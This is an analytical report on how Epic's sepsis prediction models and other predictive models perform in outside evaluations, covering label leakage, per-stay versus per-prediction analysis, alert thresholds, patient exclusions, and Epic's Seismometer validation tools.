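Most evaluators count scores until the patient meets the definition of sepsis, but clinicians often act before then. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) studied version 1 in 77,582 hospitalizations at the University of Michigan between 2018 and 2020, of which 3,766 (4.9%) involved sepsis. In 85% of the sepsis cases, staff had ordered antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test before the patient met the definition.

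The researchers treated these orders as signs that clinicians already suspected sepsis. They then found the highest score in each stay up to each of three cut-offs, using an alert threshold of 6 throughout.

| Scores counted | AUROC | Sensitivity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Scores before the patient met sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Scores before the criteria and before any of the orders | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

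The 0.87 is higher than anything Epic claimed for version 1, but it has no clinical value because it includes scores calculated after the patient already had sepsis. The middle figure is almost the same as the 0.63 in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, the 2021 study from the same university. At the strictest cut-off, the PPV was about the same as the share of all patients who had sepsis, so a patient who triggered an alert was about as likely to have sepsis as one picked at random.

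The AUROC also depended on which order the researchers used as the cut-off. It was 0.61 when they counted only scores from before fluids were ordered, and 0.53 when they counted only scores from before a blood culture was ordered. Doctors tend to order a culture when they strongly suspect an infection, so a score that rises afterwards adds little to what they know.

The researchers call the problem label leakage, meaning that information about the answer has got into the model's inputs. Version 1 used antibiotics as an input. Leakage was probably not the only cause of the drop, because a record also contains less information early in a stay. Patients with sepsis had a median of 22 laboratory and medication orders at the first treatment sign, compared with 79 when they met the criteria.

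To separate the two causes, the team built a simple comparison model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographic details and past visits, but not orders. When they moved the cut-off earlier, its AUROC fell nine points, from 0.60 to 0.51, while that of Epic's model fell 15 points, from 0.62 to 0.47. Much of the drop in Epic's model therefore seems to reflect the difficulty of early prediction. The additional six points are the better evidence that version 1 was relying on clinicians' decisions.

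The cut-off changes the figures that a hospital would use. In a hypothetical example of 1,000 stays, 100 patients have sepsis. The model flags 60 of them, but 30 of those only after a doctor has ordered antibiotics. It also flags 180 patients without sepsis.

| Treatment of the 30 late alerts | Sensitivity | PPV |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as correct | 60 of 100 = 60% | 60 of 240 = 25% |
| Drop them | 30 of 100 = 30% | 30 of 210 = 14% |
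| Count them as false | 30 of 100 = 30% | 30 of 240 = 12.5% |

If the evaluator counts every alert, there are three false alerts for each correct one. Dropping the late alerts raises that to six. Counting them as false raises it further, but is arguably closer to the experience of a nurse, who has to answer all 240 alerts. The Houston study of version 1 did something similar with alerts outside its six-hour window.

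The example applies the cut-off only to patients with sepsis. Doctors also give antibiotics to many patients who turn out not to have sepsis, and a consistent evaluator would drop late alerts for them too. If 60 of the 180 false alerts had come after an antibiotic order, the PPV would be 30 of 150, or 20%. The evaluator can get any PPV from 12.5% to 25% without changing the tool's scores.

The strictest cut-off, which counts only the scores before any order, may be too strict because an order does not always mean that the doctor suspects sepsis. A doctor may order lactate as a routine precaution, or antibiotics for an infection that has not yet led to sepsis, and a later alert could still help the doctor notice that the patient is getting worse. There is no similarly good argument for counting every score until discharge if the vendor sells the model as an early warning.

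Dutta and colleagues ran a similar check on version 2. The AUROC under Sepsis-3 did not fall when they counted only scores from before blood cultures or intravenous antibiotics. But when they counted only scores from before the first lactate order, the AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.75, so their statement that performance held up before clinicians recognised sepsis is too broad. The area under the precision-recall curve rose to 0.38 in the same analysis, which suggests that the mix of patients had also changed, so the two AUROCs may not be directly comparable.

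### The unit of analysis

Because Epic's model scores each patient many times during a stay, an evaluator has to decide what counts as one prediction. In a per-stay (encounter-level) analysis, each hospital stay contributes one score, usually the highest. In a per-prediction analysis, the evaluator checks for every score, or every hour, whether sepsis followed within a set period, called the horizon.

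Suppose a patient's score passes the threshold on Monday, Wednesday and Friday, and sepsis begins two hours after the Friday alert. In a per-stay analysis, this can count as one correct flag. In a per-prediction analysis with an eight-hour horizon, the Friday alert counts as correct and the Monday and Wednesday alerts count as false.

*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, a 2026 preprint from Tufts, evaluated version 2 of the model both per stay and per prediction on the same 31,951 hospitalizations, 1,049 of them with sepsis. The model ran silently and without local tuning. The AUROC was 0.86 per stay and 0.62 per prediction. The PPV was 14.5% per stay, or about six false alerts for each correct one, and 4% per prediction, or 24 for each correct one.

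The researchers argue that the per-stay figure is biased upward. For patients with sepsis, they had used the highest score in the eight hours before onset, which an evaluator can find only by knowing when sepsis began. This excludes any false alerts earlier in those patients' stays. For everyone else, they used the highest score of the whole stay, so sensitivity and specificity cover different lengths of time. The resulting AUROC does not match any decision a clinician faces. Patients without sepsis also had much shorter stays, with a median of 4.7 hours compared with 6.8 days for patients with sepsis, which left less time for a false alert.

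The choice of evaluation method can also make a model look worse. In *The Impact of Evaluation Strategy on Sepsis Prediction Model Performance Metrics*, Do, Rockenschaub and colleagues (2026) applied a model trained on American data to 40,132 intensive care stays in Berlin. In their per-stay analysis, they took each sepsis patient's highest score from admission to onset, and each other patient's highest score from the whole stay, up to seven days. The patients without sepsis tended to have longer periods and therefore more scores, which made them more likely to have a high score by chance and made the model look worse. When the researchers matched the lengths of time in the two groups, the per-stay AUROC rose by eight points.

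The same effect complicates the Michigan results on timing. Patients with sepsis stayed a median of 268 hours, against 86 hours for the others, so using each patient's highest score before discharge gave the sepsis patients more chances of a high score. But they met the sepsis criteria after a median of five hours. When only scores from before that point counted, five hours of scores from a typical sepsis patient were compared with 86 hours from a typical patient without sepsis. The 0.87 from the first method is therefore probably too high and the 0.62 from the second too low, and some of the difference between them is unrelated to what the doctors had ordered.

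Per-prediction analysis avoids choosing a score with hindsight, and Do and colleagues prefer it because clinicians monitor patients continuously. But the Tufts researchers acknowledge that its results depend on the horizon and are hard to translate into clinical terms. At the four health systems in the study by Wong and colleagues, the PPV was 2% to 4% and the AUROC was 0.75 to 0.86 with a four-hour horizon. Counting an alert as correct if sepsis began at any later point in the stay raised the PPV to between 13% and 26% but lowered the AUROC to between 0.72 and 0.83. A vendor could report the AUROC from the short horizon and the PPV from the long one.

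The evaluator also has to decide how much long stays should count. At Oregon Health & Science University, one of the four systems, a quarter of patients had about 400 scores or more, and another quarter had 18 or fewer. Without adjustment, a few long stays can dominate the result. For this reason, Do and colleagues gave each score from a long stay less weight.

The 24-point gap at Tufts is unusually large. Wong and colleagues found that, with a four-hour horizon, version 2's AUROC was three to seven points lower when calculated per prediction than per stay. Dutta and colleagues found a five-point difference with an eight-hour horizon. Unlike the others, the Tufts model was untuned, but that cannot easily explain the gap because both Tufts analyses used the same scores.

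A likelier explanation is that the Tufts team computed the AUROC separately for each hour after admission and then averaged the results. This method never compares a patient who has just arrived with one on the third day. High scores and sepsis were both more common early in the stay, so an AUROC pooled across all hours partly reflects how long patients have been in hospital, rather than how well the tool distinguishes between patients at the same point in their stays. Both methods are valid, but a reader who sees only "prediction-level AUROC" cannot tell which was used.

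The Tufts team also simulated muting, in which the system suppresses further alerts for eight hours after one fires. The AUROC fell to 0.53, close to chance. The researchers suggest that early false alerts in patients who later developed sepsis had suppressed the alerts that would have mattered. Many hospitals mute alerts to spare their staff repeated interruptions, so an evaluator who ignores muting may be testing a different system from the one nurses use.

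### The alert threshold

The same threshold can catch a different share of sepsis cases at each hospital. To catch 60% of cases with version 2, Wong and colleagues needed a threshold of 14 at the University of Michigan, 29 at Oregon Health & Science University, 35 at MetroHealth and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta. Epic recommended a threshold of 25 to the Tufts team for its initial evaluation. That threshold would have caught fewer than 60% of cases at Michigan and more than 60% at Emory, though with more false alerts there than a threshold of 37.

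Wong and colleagues set the threshold separately for each system so that they could compare positive predictive values at equal sensitivity. This is sensible for research, but it was possible only because they already knew which patients had sepsis. A hospital that sets a threshold in advance may find that the threshold catches 45% of cases or 75%.

The best threshold varies within a health system too. Dutta and colleagues looked for the score that best balanced sensitivity and specificity. For all encounters it was 9, which had a sensitivity of 82% for Sepsis-3 and a PPV of 11%. For patients admitted through the emergency department it was 18, which had a sensitivity of 69% and a PPV of 20%. The second PPV is higher, but 36% of those emergency patients would have reached the threshold of 18, compared with 21% of all patients at the threshold of 9.

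This way of choosing a threshold treats a one-point gain in sensitivity as worth a one-point loss in specificity. When only 3% of patients have sepsis, that trade adds about 33 false alerts for each extra case caught. A hospital may accept that, but it should make the decision itself rather than leave it to a formula.

An evaluator who tries many thresholds and reports the best one also tends to overstate how well the model will do on new patients. The effect is probably small with nearly 200,000 encounters, but it could be considerable at a small hospital with 40 cases of sepsis. The usual remedy is to choose the threshold on one group of patients and test it on another.

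Some hospitals may find that no threshold is good enough. Kamran and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that a PPV of about 60% might be a reasonable compromise between useful alerts and alert fatigue. At Mass General Brigham the PPV never rose above 50%, even at high scores that few patients reached.

Sensitivity and PPV also don't measure how often the alarm sounds and staff have to respond. Do and colleagues set their model's threshold to give 80% sensitivity in both of their datasets. At that threshold, patients without sepsis generated 0.25 alarms an hour in the American data and 0.55 in the Berlin data, or about six and 13 a day. Silencing repeat alarms for four hours cut these to between one and four a day.

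### What to settle before the results are known

An evaluator can settle most of these choices in writing before looking at any results. The plan should include the label as working code, with its rule for dating onset and its exclusions. It should specify the last moment a score counts, for patients with and without sepsis, as well as the unit of analysis, the horizon and the weight given to long stays. The evaluator can choose the threshold later if the plan specifies how and on which patients. If the hospital intends to mute alerts, the evaluator should mute them the same way in the test.

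A written plan prevents an evaluator from trying several rules and reporting the most flattering result. It does less to restrain a vendor that has run its model many times and already knows which definition makes the model look best, so the plan should also follow from how the hospital will use the model. A per-stay AUROC may be a good choice for the main result if the hospital will use the score once, to put patients on a watch list, but it cannot be the main result if nurses will get an alert each time the score passes the threshold.

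When experts disagree, as they do about the definition of sepsis, the evaluator can report the result under each option. Dutta and colleagues did this for three definitions, and Kamran and colleagues for three cut-offs. This takes little work once the scores are in a database, and it lets a buyer see how much the headline figure depends on such choices.

Outside evaluators have and use the same freedom as vendors to choose how they analyze and report results. Dutta and colleagues wrote in their summary that performance was "highest for Sepsis-3", which is true of precision, but the AUROC was highest for SEP-1. *AI-Based Sepsis Prediction in Hospitalized Adults*, a 2026 systematic review, divided studies into those predicting sepsis up to four hours ahead and those predicting it earlier. The reviewers disclosed that they chose the four-hour cutoff after the fact. The earlier predictions had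 the higher pooled AUROC, 0.926 against 0.894, although predicting further ahead should be harder. The intervals overlapped widely, and the studies had defined their prediction windows differently.

Some developers disclose choices that favour their own model. *Development and Validation of a Machine Learning Model for Early Prediction*, a study of a French sepsis tool called SEPSI Score, states that its test favoured the model. The developers took data from around the onset of sepsis for patients who had it, and from random times for those who did not.

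Researchers with nothing to sell can still gain from a striking result, since a paper showing that a widely used product fails will probably attract more attention than one showing that it works moderately well. They therefore have some reason to prefer a strict cut-off or a per-prediction analysis, just as a vendor has some reason to prefer more lenient choices. Cohen and colleagues published all the code for their study, so anyone with access to the same public data can change the onset rule and see how that affects the result.

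## Whether the gap persists in version 2 and in Epic's other models

The worst results for Epic's sepsis model come from version 1. Outside tests of version 2 mostly agree with the accuracy that Epic reports, but that agreement depends on leaving some patients out. Some of Epic's other predictive models perform about as well as Epic reported, but for others, the outside studies used patients too different from Epic's to show whether they do.

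### What Epic changed in 2022

Version 2 replaces version 1's weighted sum with gradient-boosted trees. A decision tree sorts patients through a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the heart rate is above 110, and assigns a risk to each group. The training software builds one small tree, then adds many more, each built to correct the remaining errors. The score combines all the trees. Such a model can learn that a fast heart rate is more worrying when blood pressure is also low, which version 1 could do only if its developers had added that combination as a separate input.

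Epic also changed the label from billing codes to Sepsis-3. It told Becker's that doctors from leading healthcare organizations had helped it choose the definition.

Hospitals can now also train the model on their own patients. Dutta and colleagues report that at Mass General Brigham, Epic specified the type of model, the inputs and the training settings. The health system's staff matched each input to the right field in its records and trained the model on its earlier patient encounters. Two hospitals using version 2 can therefore have different models. Epic's accuracy figures come from the three health systems where it first developed version 2, so a customer that retrains the model will use one that Epic never tested.

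Hospitals have been slow to switch to version 2. In May 2025, almost three years after its release, Epic reported that 125 organizations were using version 1 and 78 were using version 2. Version 2 had gained another 17 organizations by August, but version 1's poor results still applied to a widely used product.

### The test at four health systems

Wong and colleagues studied 227,091 encounters at four health systems that had just started using version 2. Of these, 7,401 involved sepsis under the Sepsis-3 definition. Andrew Wong and Karandeep Singh, who both worked on the critical Michigan study of 2021, were among the authors.

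| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC per stay | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold that caught 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| PPV per stay at that threshold | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Alerts per case of sepsis within 12 hours | 35 | 26 | 22 | 21 |
| Alerts per case of sepsis later in the stay | 8 | 4 | 7 | 4 |

In a video call in February 2025, two Epic employees told the researchers that the AUROC at Epic's three sites was 0.83 to 0.86. Michigan's result is just below that range and Emory's and MetroHealth's are above it, so the gap has closed on this measure. Dutta and colleagues quote a slightly higher range from Epic, 0.84 to 0.88, and a PPV of 14% to 20% at 60% sensitivity. Outside PPV results also fall on both sides of Epic's range.

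Other tests support this. Dutta and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.89 at Mass General Brigham. They also cite a 2025 study by Currey and Tarabichi in the emergency department of a safety-net hospital, which treats many poor and uninsured patients. That study found an AUROC of 0.90 for version 2 and 0.77 for version 1. Currey and Tarabichi also worked on the four-system study, so their result is not fully independent of it.

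Version 1, running silently at the same four systems, had an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.84. Version 2 did better at every site and every threshold, and its PPV at 60% sensitivity was nearly twice as high. But the comparison favours version 2, because the researchers judged both models by the Sepsis-3 definition, on which Epic had trained only version 2, and because clinicians also saw version 2's alerts, which may have influenced which patients met that definition.

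Wong and colleagues acknowledge the second problem and point out that the sepsis rate did not change after the switch, and that version 1 had been triggering alerts before it. The result from Mass General Brigham is more reassuring because the model ran silently there and could not have influenced anyone's orders.

The clearest improvement is in timing. When Wong and colleagues moved the cut-off to the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture, the AUROC fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90. Version 1's AUROC had dropped to 0.47 in a similar test at Michigan. Among the cases that version 2 caught, the median alert came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before the first such order, depending on the health system. The matter isn't settled, though, because the AUROC dropped to 0.75 at Mass General Brigham when Dutta and colleagues counted only scores from before a lactate order.

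All four systems had trained version 2 on their own patients, so the study cannot show how much the local training helped. The Tufts team used the model without local training and still found a per-stay AUROC of 0.86, so some of the improvement probably comes from the new label and the new type of model.

Performance still varies despite local training. Michigan and Oregon, which had the two lowest AUROCs, are large referral centres with more sepsis and longer stays. Fewer than half of their sepsis cases began in the emergency department, compared with 60% at MetroHealth and 72% at Emory. At Mass General Brigham, the AUROC for sepsis within eight hours was 0.90 in the emergency department, 0.82 on the wards and 0.76 in intensive care. The University of Michigan had reported that version 1 also did worst at the hospitals with the sickest patients.

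Epic's range and the outside one therefore agree less closely than they appear to. MetroHealth's many short visits probably raised its AUROC, as emergency visits without admission did at Mass General Brigham. A buyer would need to know the patient mix at Epic's three sites to judge whether 0.83 to 0.86 was a strong result or an ordinary one.

The workload is still heavy. At Michigan, staff would have to deal with 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that began within 12 hours, and 69 for each case that began within four hours. Suppressing repeat alerts for eight hours reduced the number of alerts but did not make the remaining ones much more accurate.

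The figures for the whole stay look better partly because they count very early alerts as correct. In a quarter of the cases the model detected at Oregon, the score first passed the threshold more than 81 hours before the patient met the sepsis criteria. An alert that early may have reflected a different problem.

### The patients left out in the first hour

Epic advises customers to disregard a patient's scores during the first hour if the result of a complete blood count, a routine test, is not yet available. Epic had found in its own tests that these early scores varied widely. Some patients met the sepsis criteria within that hour without a blood count result, so they had no valid score before onset. Wong and colleagues followed Epic's advice and excluded these patients.

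This removed 9.8% of sepsis cases at Emory, 15.4% at Oregon, 20.0% at MetroHealth and 30.1% at Michigan. That left the 7,401 cases, and the published percentages imply that the researchers excluded about 1,670 others.

Of every 1,000 patients with sepsis at Michigan, the exclusion removes 301. At a threshold of 14, the model catches 60% of the other 699, or 419 patients. If the excluded patients get no usable alert, the model catches 42% of all sepsis cases. The same calculation gives 48% at MetroHealth, 51% at Oregon and 54% at Emory.

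A researcher who wants to know how well the model predicts later sepsis can reasonably exclude patients who already have it on arrival. No model can give them much warning, and many had probably received antibiotics or a culture order because staff already suspected an infection. For a hospital buying the tool to find sepsis in its emergency department, 42% is the more useful number, because the excluded patients are among those the hospital wants to find.

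The number of patients excluded also depends on the hospital's laboratory. Wong and colleagues note that hospitals differ in how reliably they can draw and analyse blood within an hour. A hospital with slower tests will exclude more patients from the evaluation, yet its reported sensitivity can stay at 60%.

Version 1 had no such rule, but the researchers removed the same patients from its results to keep the comparison fair. Version 1's figures in this study are therefore not strictly comparable with those from earlier tests.

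Here the vendor's advice affected an independent evaluation, even though the vendor took no part in it. Wong and colleagues reported the share excluded at each site, so readers can work out how the exclusions affect the result. A hospital reading a vendor's report should look for the same figure, especially if the report gives only an AUROC or a sensitivity.

### Epic's other models

Patel and colleagues gathered 22 outside studies of Epic's models published up to August 2025. Their sepsis results are all for version 1. The table shows Epic's figures beside the pooled figures from the outside studies, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets where available.

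| Model | Epic's AUROC | Pooled outside AUROC | Outside studies | Heterogeneity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deterioration | 0.80 (0.75 to 0.84) | 0.79 (0.77 to 0.80) | 7 | 97.2% |
| Sepsis, version 1 | 0.76 to 0.83 | 0.65 (0.61 to 0.70) | 3 | 99.7% |
| Readmission | 0.73 (0.73 to 0.74) | 0.70 (0.68 to 0.73) | 5 | 93.6% |
| End of life | 0.89 (0.89 to 0.90) | 0.76 (0.67 to 0.83) | 3 | 96.9% |
| No-show | 0.77 | about 0.62 | 2 | 98.6% |

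The review concludes that the sepsis, readmission and end-of-life models fell short of Epic's claims, because Epic's intervals for these models do not overlap with the pooled ones. That conclusion is well supported for sepsis but much less so for the other two models.

For sepsis, the comparison of intervals is not quite valid, because Patel and colleagues treat Epic's 0.76 to 0.83 as a confidence interval when it appears to be the range of results across three sites. A range shows how much the sites differed, not how uncertain their average is. The individual results are more convincing, since none of the 11 in the review reached even 0.76. Version 1 did reach it at Prisma Health and at one or more of the four systems, but the review covered neither study.

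*Early clinical evaluation of a vendor developed pediatric artificial intelligence sepsis model* (2025) tested a sepsis model for children at two emergency departments, accounting for the alert threshold and when alerts appeared in practice. This model also performed worse than its vendor had reported.

Epic's interval for its readmission model starts at 0.73, where the pooled interval from outside studies ends, so as printed they touch. The pooled figure includes some unusual groups. One study, with an AUROC of 0.51, covered 467 patients receiving intravenous antibiotics outside hospital. Another covered cancer patients, and a third took place in Switzerland. The other four results come from general inpatients at three hospitals around Duke University and at Denver Health. They range from 0.71 to 0.76, with a simple average of 0.73, the same as Epic's figure.

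Epic's end-of-life index estimates an adult's risk of dying within a year. Three outside studies have tested it, each on a narrower group than adults in general. One covered 215,731 people aged 65 or older and found an AUROC of 0.82. The other two covered patients with cancer, about 2,150 in all, and found 0.73 and 0.71. The study that found 0.71 measured deaths within six months, although Epic had designed the index for one year.

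The pooled figure of 0.76 is close to the simple average of the three results because the usual method of pooling gives studies nearly equal weight, whatever their size, when they disagree this much. The study of older people had 99% of the patients but counted for only about a third of the result. Even its 0.82 is not directly comparable with Epic's 0.89, because age is a strong predictor of death and deaths are easier to predict when the patients include young adults.

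One of the cancer studies allows a closer comparison because it reports Epic's own AUROC for cancer patients, which was 0.86, lower than Epic's general figure. Gensheimer, Lu and Ramchandran (2025), in *Comparison of 1-year mortality predictions from vendor-supplied versus academic model*, tested the index on 1,283 Stanford outpatients with metastatic cancer and found an AUROC of 0.73. Epic had warned customers that the index might suit cancer patients less well, because records often lack the cancer's stage in a form the model can use. Some of the difference between Epic's cancer figure and Stanford's may arise because all the Stanford patients had advanced disease, which makes them harder to tell apart.

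A model that the Stanford researchers had built reached 0.82 on the same patients, so the task was feasible. Their model had some advantages over Epic's. The researchers had trained it on metastatic cancer patients from their own health system, and its 4,279 inputs included phrases from doctors' notes.

Gensheimer and colleagues overstate this advantage in one respect. They report a PPV of 65% for the Stanford model and 38% for Epic's when each flagged 484 patients. The 65% figure can't be right, because 65% of 484 is about 315 and only 297 patients died within the year. The reported sensitivity of 75% implies about 223 correct flags, for a PPV of 46%. The Stanford model still leads, but by eight points rather than 27. The error favours the researchers' own model, though nothing suggests that it was deliberate, and readers can find it because the researchers published the counts.

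The no-show model predicts whether a patient will miss an appointment. The two pooled studies tested different versions. *External Validation of an EHR-Based Model for Risk of Patient No-Show* (Agovi, Serdarevic and colleagues, 2025) tested version 1 on 92,457 primary care patients in north Texas and found an AUROC of 0.58. The average predicted risk was almost exactly right, but the model overestimated the risk for high-risk patients and underestimated it for low-risk ones.

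The ranking improved when Agovi and colleagues used either Epic's rules for which appointments to include or version 2's definition of a missed appointment, but each change made the predicted risks less accurate. Some of the gap for this model therefore depends on how the evaluators set up the test.

Mason, Friedman and colleagues (2023), in *No-show Prediction Model Performance Among People With HIV*, tested version 2 on 1,406 appointments in Chicago. The AUROC was 0.65, while Epic had reported 0.71 to 0.81 for that version. Both versions did worse than Epic reported, but the pooled 0.62 is not an estimate for either one. The patients in one study came from a safety-net health system and those in the other had HIV, so both groups may differ from Epic's.

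A later study, *Estimated no-show rate from the electronic record strongly correlates with endoscopy no-show*, was more favourable. It found that patients with a higher predicted risk from Epic missed endoscopy appointments more often, although the actual no-show rate was higher overall than predicted. A clinic could use such predictions to decide how many extra patients to book. They may still be poor at identifying which individual patients will miss an appointment, which is closer to what an AUROC measures.

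Epic's deterioration index predicts whether a ward patient will die or need an unplanned move to intensive care. The average of the 15 outside results almost exactly matches Epic's, but individual results range from 0.63, in a group of 500 Covid patients, to 0.85. Eight of the 15 lie outside the pooled confidence interval of 0.77 to 0.80, so a hospital should expect its own result to vary much more than that. Epic's wider interval, 0.75 to 0.84, is a better guide to the likely range.

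Epic's model for predicting death in intensive care also came close to its advertised accuracy. The Mayo Clinic found an AUROC of 0.89 among 63,775 patients, compared with Epic's figure of 0.90.

All six models for which both figures exist did worse in outside evaluations, although two lost only a point. Models normally do somewhat worse on new patients, even when the developer has nothing to sell. Epic had a commercial interest in all six, so the conflict of interest alone cannot explain why some lost more than others. The outcome each model predicts may be part of the explanation. Deaths and transfers to intensive care are clearly recorded, whereas an evaluator has to choose a definition of sepsis. The end-of-life index is an exception because it also predicts death, and its shortfall probably has more to do with the patients researchers tested it on.

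## Dashboards and testing software supplied by the vendor

Hospitals can use Epic's own software to produce their own figures on how well Epic's models work. The company released its AI Trust and Assurance Suite on 21 May 2024, according to Becker's *Epic releases AI validation suite*. The suite collects a model's scores and the patients' outcomes from the health record, matches them and shows the results on a dashboard. Epic also published Seismometer, a free, open-source tool, on the code-sharing site GitHub, where anyone can read and run the code that does the calculations.

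### From scores to charts

Seismometer runs in a notebook, a document that combines code with charts. A hospital's data scientist gives it two tables and a configuration file. In the example in Epic's *Getting Started*, the first table has one row per score and lists a patient who scores 0.5 at 8:00 and 0.99 at 8:15. The second has one row per event and shows the same patient meeting the Sepsis-3 definition at 10:36 and a CDC definition at 10:45, so a hospital can test one set of scores against both definitions.

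The configuration file holds most of the choices that changed the results in the studies of Epic's sepsis models. Epic's *User Guide* and its reference page *seismometer.configuration.model.Event* describe the main settings.

| Setting | What it decides | Default |
|---|---|---|
| Primary target | Which event counts as the outcome | None; the user must name one |
| Window | How many hours of scores before the event count | No limit |
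| Offset | How long before the event the window closes | 0 hours |
| Aggregation | Which score represents the whole stay | The highest |

Suppose a doctor orders antibiotics at noon for a patient who meets the sepsis definition at 2 p.m. The score is 12 all morning and rises to 40 at 1 p.m., above the alert threshold of 25. With a six-hour window and no offset, the software counts scores from 8 a.m. to 2 p.m. and records a correct alert. With a two-hour offset, it counts scores from 6 a.m. to noon and records a missed case.

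The window can also reintroduce a problem from the Tufts study. The software ignores scores outside the window for patients who had the event but seems to keep every score for the others, so an analysis of each patient's highest score would cover different lengths of time for the two groups.

The notebook shows most results both per stay and per prediction. One chart plots sensitivity against the share of patients flagged, which helps a hospital estimate the workload at each threshold. Another shows the time from the scores to the event, but it includes only patients who had the event, so it leaves out false alerts.

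A fairness audit compares the tool's results for each group of patients with its results for the largest group. With the tolerance set at 25%, the audit flags any ratio above 1.25 or below 0.8. If sensitivity is 60% in the largest group, the audit flags a group at 47% but not a group at 50%, though a hospital may well think a ten-point gap deserves attention.

Epic's guide appears to explain the calibration curve backwards. It describes the curve as the observed rate plotted against the predicted probability, and says that points above the diagonal mean the model is overconfident. On such a chart, those points mean that more patients had the outcome than the model predicted, so the model underestimated the risk. Outsiders can catch a mistake like this because Epic published the guide.

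### Who has used the suite

*Epic's Open-Source Tool Designed to Help Evaluate AI Models* (Gamble, 2025) reports that Michigan Medicine used Seismometer to validate its sepsis model. The article is a short summary of a news report and gives no figures. Christopher Longhurst, chief medical officer at UC San Diego Health, told Fierce Healthcare before the suite's release that it would become part of the health system's oversight of AI.

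For the most formal test of the suite, Duke Health and UW Health in Wisconsin agreed to study how well it supports local testing and monitoring. Both are sites in the Health AI Partnership, a group of health systems that develops good practice for AI. According to a correction in Axios' *Epic releases first open-source tool to test, monitor AI models*, only these two sites, not the whole partnership, would use the suite.

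According to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic releases open-source AI validation tool for health systems*, the partnership planned to share its results with Epic to help the company make the tools easier for community and rural hospitals to use. Epic also planned to study a predictive model with the partnership and the University of Wisconsin. UW Health and Epic also co-hosted a roundtable, described in their *Final Report of the Roundtable on Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* (2024).

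Such ties are normal between a vendor and a large customer, and user feedback is a sensible way to improve software. But neither site appears to have published results, so there is little public evidence on whether the suite helps hospitals find problems they would otherwise miss.

### The objection and Epic's answer

Fierce Healthcare reported that some people in the field thought a company with so much influence over the market should not build the tools for judging AI models. Corey Miller, a vice president at Epic, answered that the tool was "completely agnostic to any of our code" and that Epic had designed it for other developers' predictive models as well as its own. He also pointed out that the tool was on GitHub, where Epic did not control access to it.

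How far this answers the objection depends on whether the customer can read the code, choose the outcome and extract the raw records.

Customers and critics can both read Seismometer's code, so a biased formula would be very hard to hide. The code that extracts data from the health record is harder to inspect. For this step, Epic's *Integration Guide* refers users to a separate setup guide for the suite, with a warning that some vendors' links may open only for licensed customers. If the extraction misses some antibiotic orders, the label will be wrong before Seismometer calculates anything. Epic promotes the suite mainly as a way to save hospitals the work of data mapping, so the suite's most useful part may also be the hardest for outsiders to check.

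The customer can also choose the outcome label. Epic's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* explains how to supply a finished outcome column instead of a table of events. But many hospitals will probably start with the model developer's label, which for Epic's sepsis model means Epic's own. Epic tells users that the developer "should provide much of the detail" of the configuration file, which they can then modify. A university hospital may rewrite the file, but a small hospital without a data scientist will probably accept it, along with its label and time window.

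The raw records are the easiest part, because Seismometer reads ordinary data files with a row for every score. A hospital that has these files can give them to a statistician to repeat the analysis in other software.

Miller's answer therefore responds well to the suspicion that Epic might manipulate the calculations. It responds less well to concerns about the vendor's influence over default settings, and Epic's sepsis results have depended much more on labels and time windows than on the calculations. Even so, a hospital can inspect and change far more in Seismometer than in a model brief.

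### Judging generated text

At its release in 2024, the suite could not evaluate generative AI. Someone has to read and judge an AI-generated summary of a patient's record, because there is no simple outcome to check it against and it can leave out an important allergy even when every sentence is accurate.

Epic's public code page now lists a second package, evaluation-instruments. Epic also helped develop the Provider Documentation Summarization Quality Instrument (PDSQI-9), a scoring sheet that rates AI-written summaries on nine qualities, such as accuracy, thoroughness and organisation. CU Anschutz's *Evaluating AI in Clinical Summarization* names the other partners as the University of Colorado, which led the work, the University of Wisconsin–Madison, UW Health and Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center.

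Doctors take about ten minutes to score one summary, so researchers tried having another language model do it. *Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare* used 200 patient summaries, 40 of them reserved for testing. *Artificial Authority* reports the best-known result, in which a judge built on OpenAI's o3-mini took 22 seconds per summary and its scores agreed well with the doctors'. The intraclass correlation was 0.82 (95% confidence interval 0.77 to 0.85; 1 is perfect agreement).

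This is fast enough to check every summary a hospital produces. But a judge with high average agreement could still miss a rare and dangerous error, such as an invented diagnosis, and 40 test summaries are too few to find out whether it would.

For a tool like this, the customer needs to be able to read the instructions given to the judge, choose which qualities it scores, and keep each summary with the notes it was based on. If the judge is the same language model that writes the summaries, it may miss the kinds of mistake it tends to make.

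### Activity logs and the time clinicians spend

EHR vendors also measure how people use their software. An EHR records when a user opens a chart, types a note or sends a message. Epic's Signal tool turns these activity logs into figures such as minutes spent on notes and work done after hours. Managers and researchers originally used such figures to study the burden of paperwork, and now also use them to judge AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the note.

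The logs record actions, so measuring time requires a rule for counting pauses. *Using event logs to observe interactions with electronic health records* (Rule, Melnick and Apathy, 2022) reports that Epic stops counting after five seconds without activity. Cerner, now Oracle Health, counts all the time between actions less than 45 seconds apart, or any minute with enough typing, clicking or mouse movement. If a doctor reads a note for 40 seconds without touching the mouse or keyboard, Cerner's rule counts the whole 40 seconds and Epic's counts five at most.

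This could matter a great deal when measuring the effect of a scribe. A doctor writing a note without one types almost continuously, so Epic's method counts nearly all of that time. A doctor with a scribe spends more of the time reading a draft, and the method may miss some of that reading. The log could then show a larger time saving than the doctor had.

*Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden* (Preiksaitis, Alvarez and colleagues, 2026), a Stanford study of 10,344 encounters, relied on this kind of measure. The scribe was Microsoft's, and Stanford had worked with Epic to build it into Epic's mobile app. Epic's algorithms applied the five-second rule and added up the active time for each hour. The researchers decided which activities counted as work on notes, but not which seconds counted as active. They found a saving of 73 seconds per encounter during the shift.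 Their statistical checks on the choice of patients could not show whether Epic's algorithms had missed some of the time spent reading.

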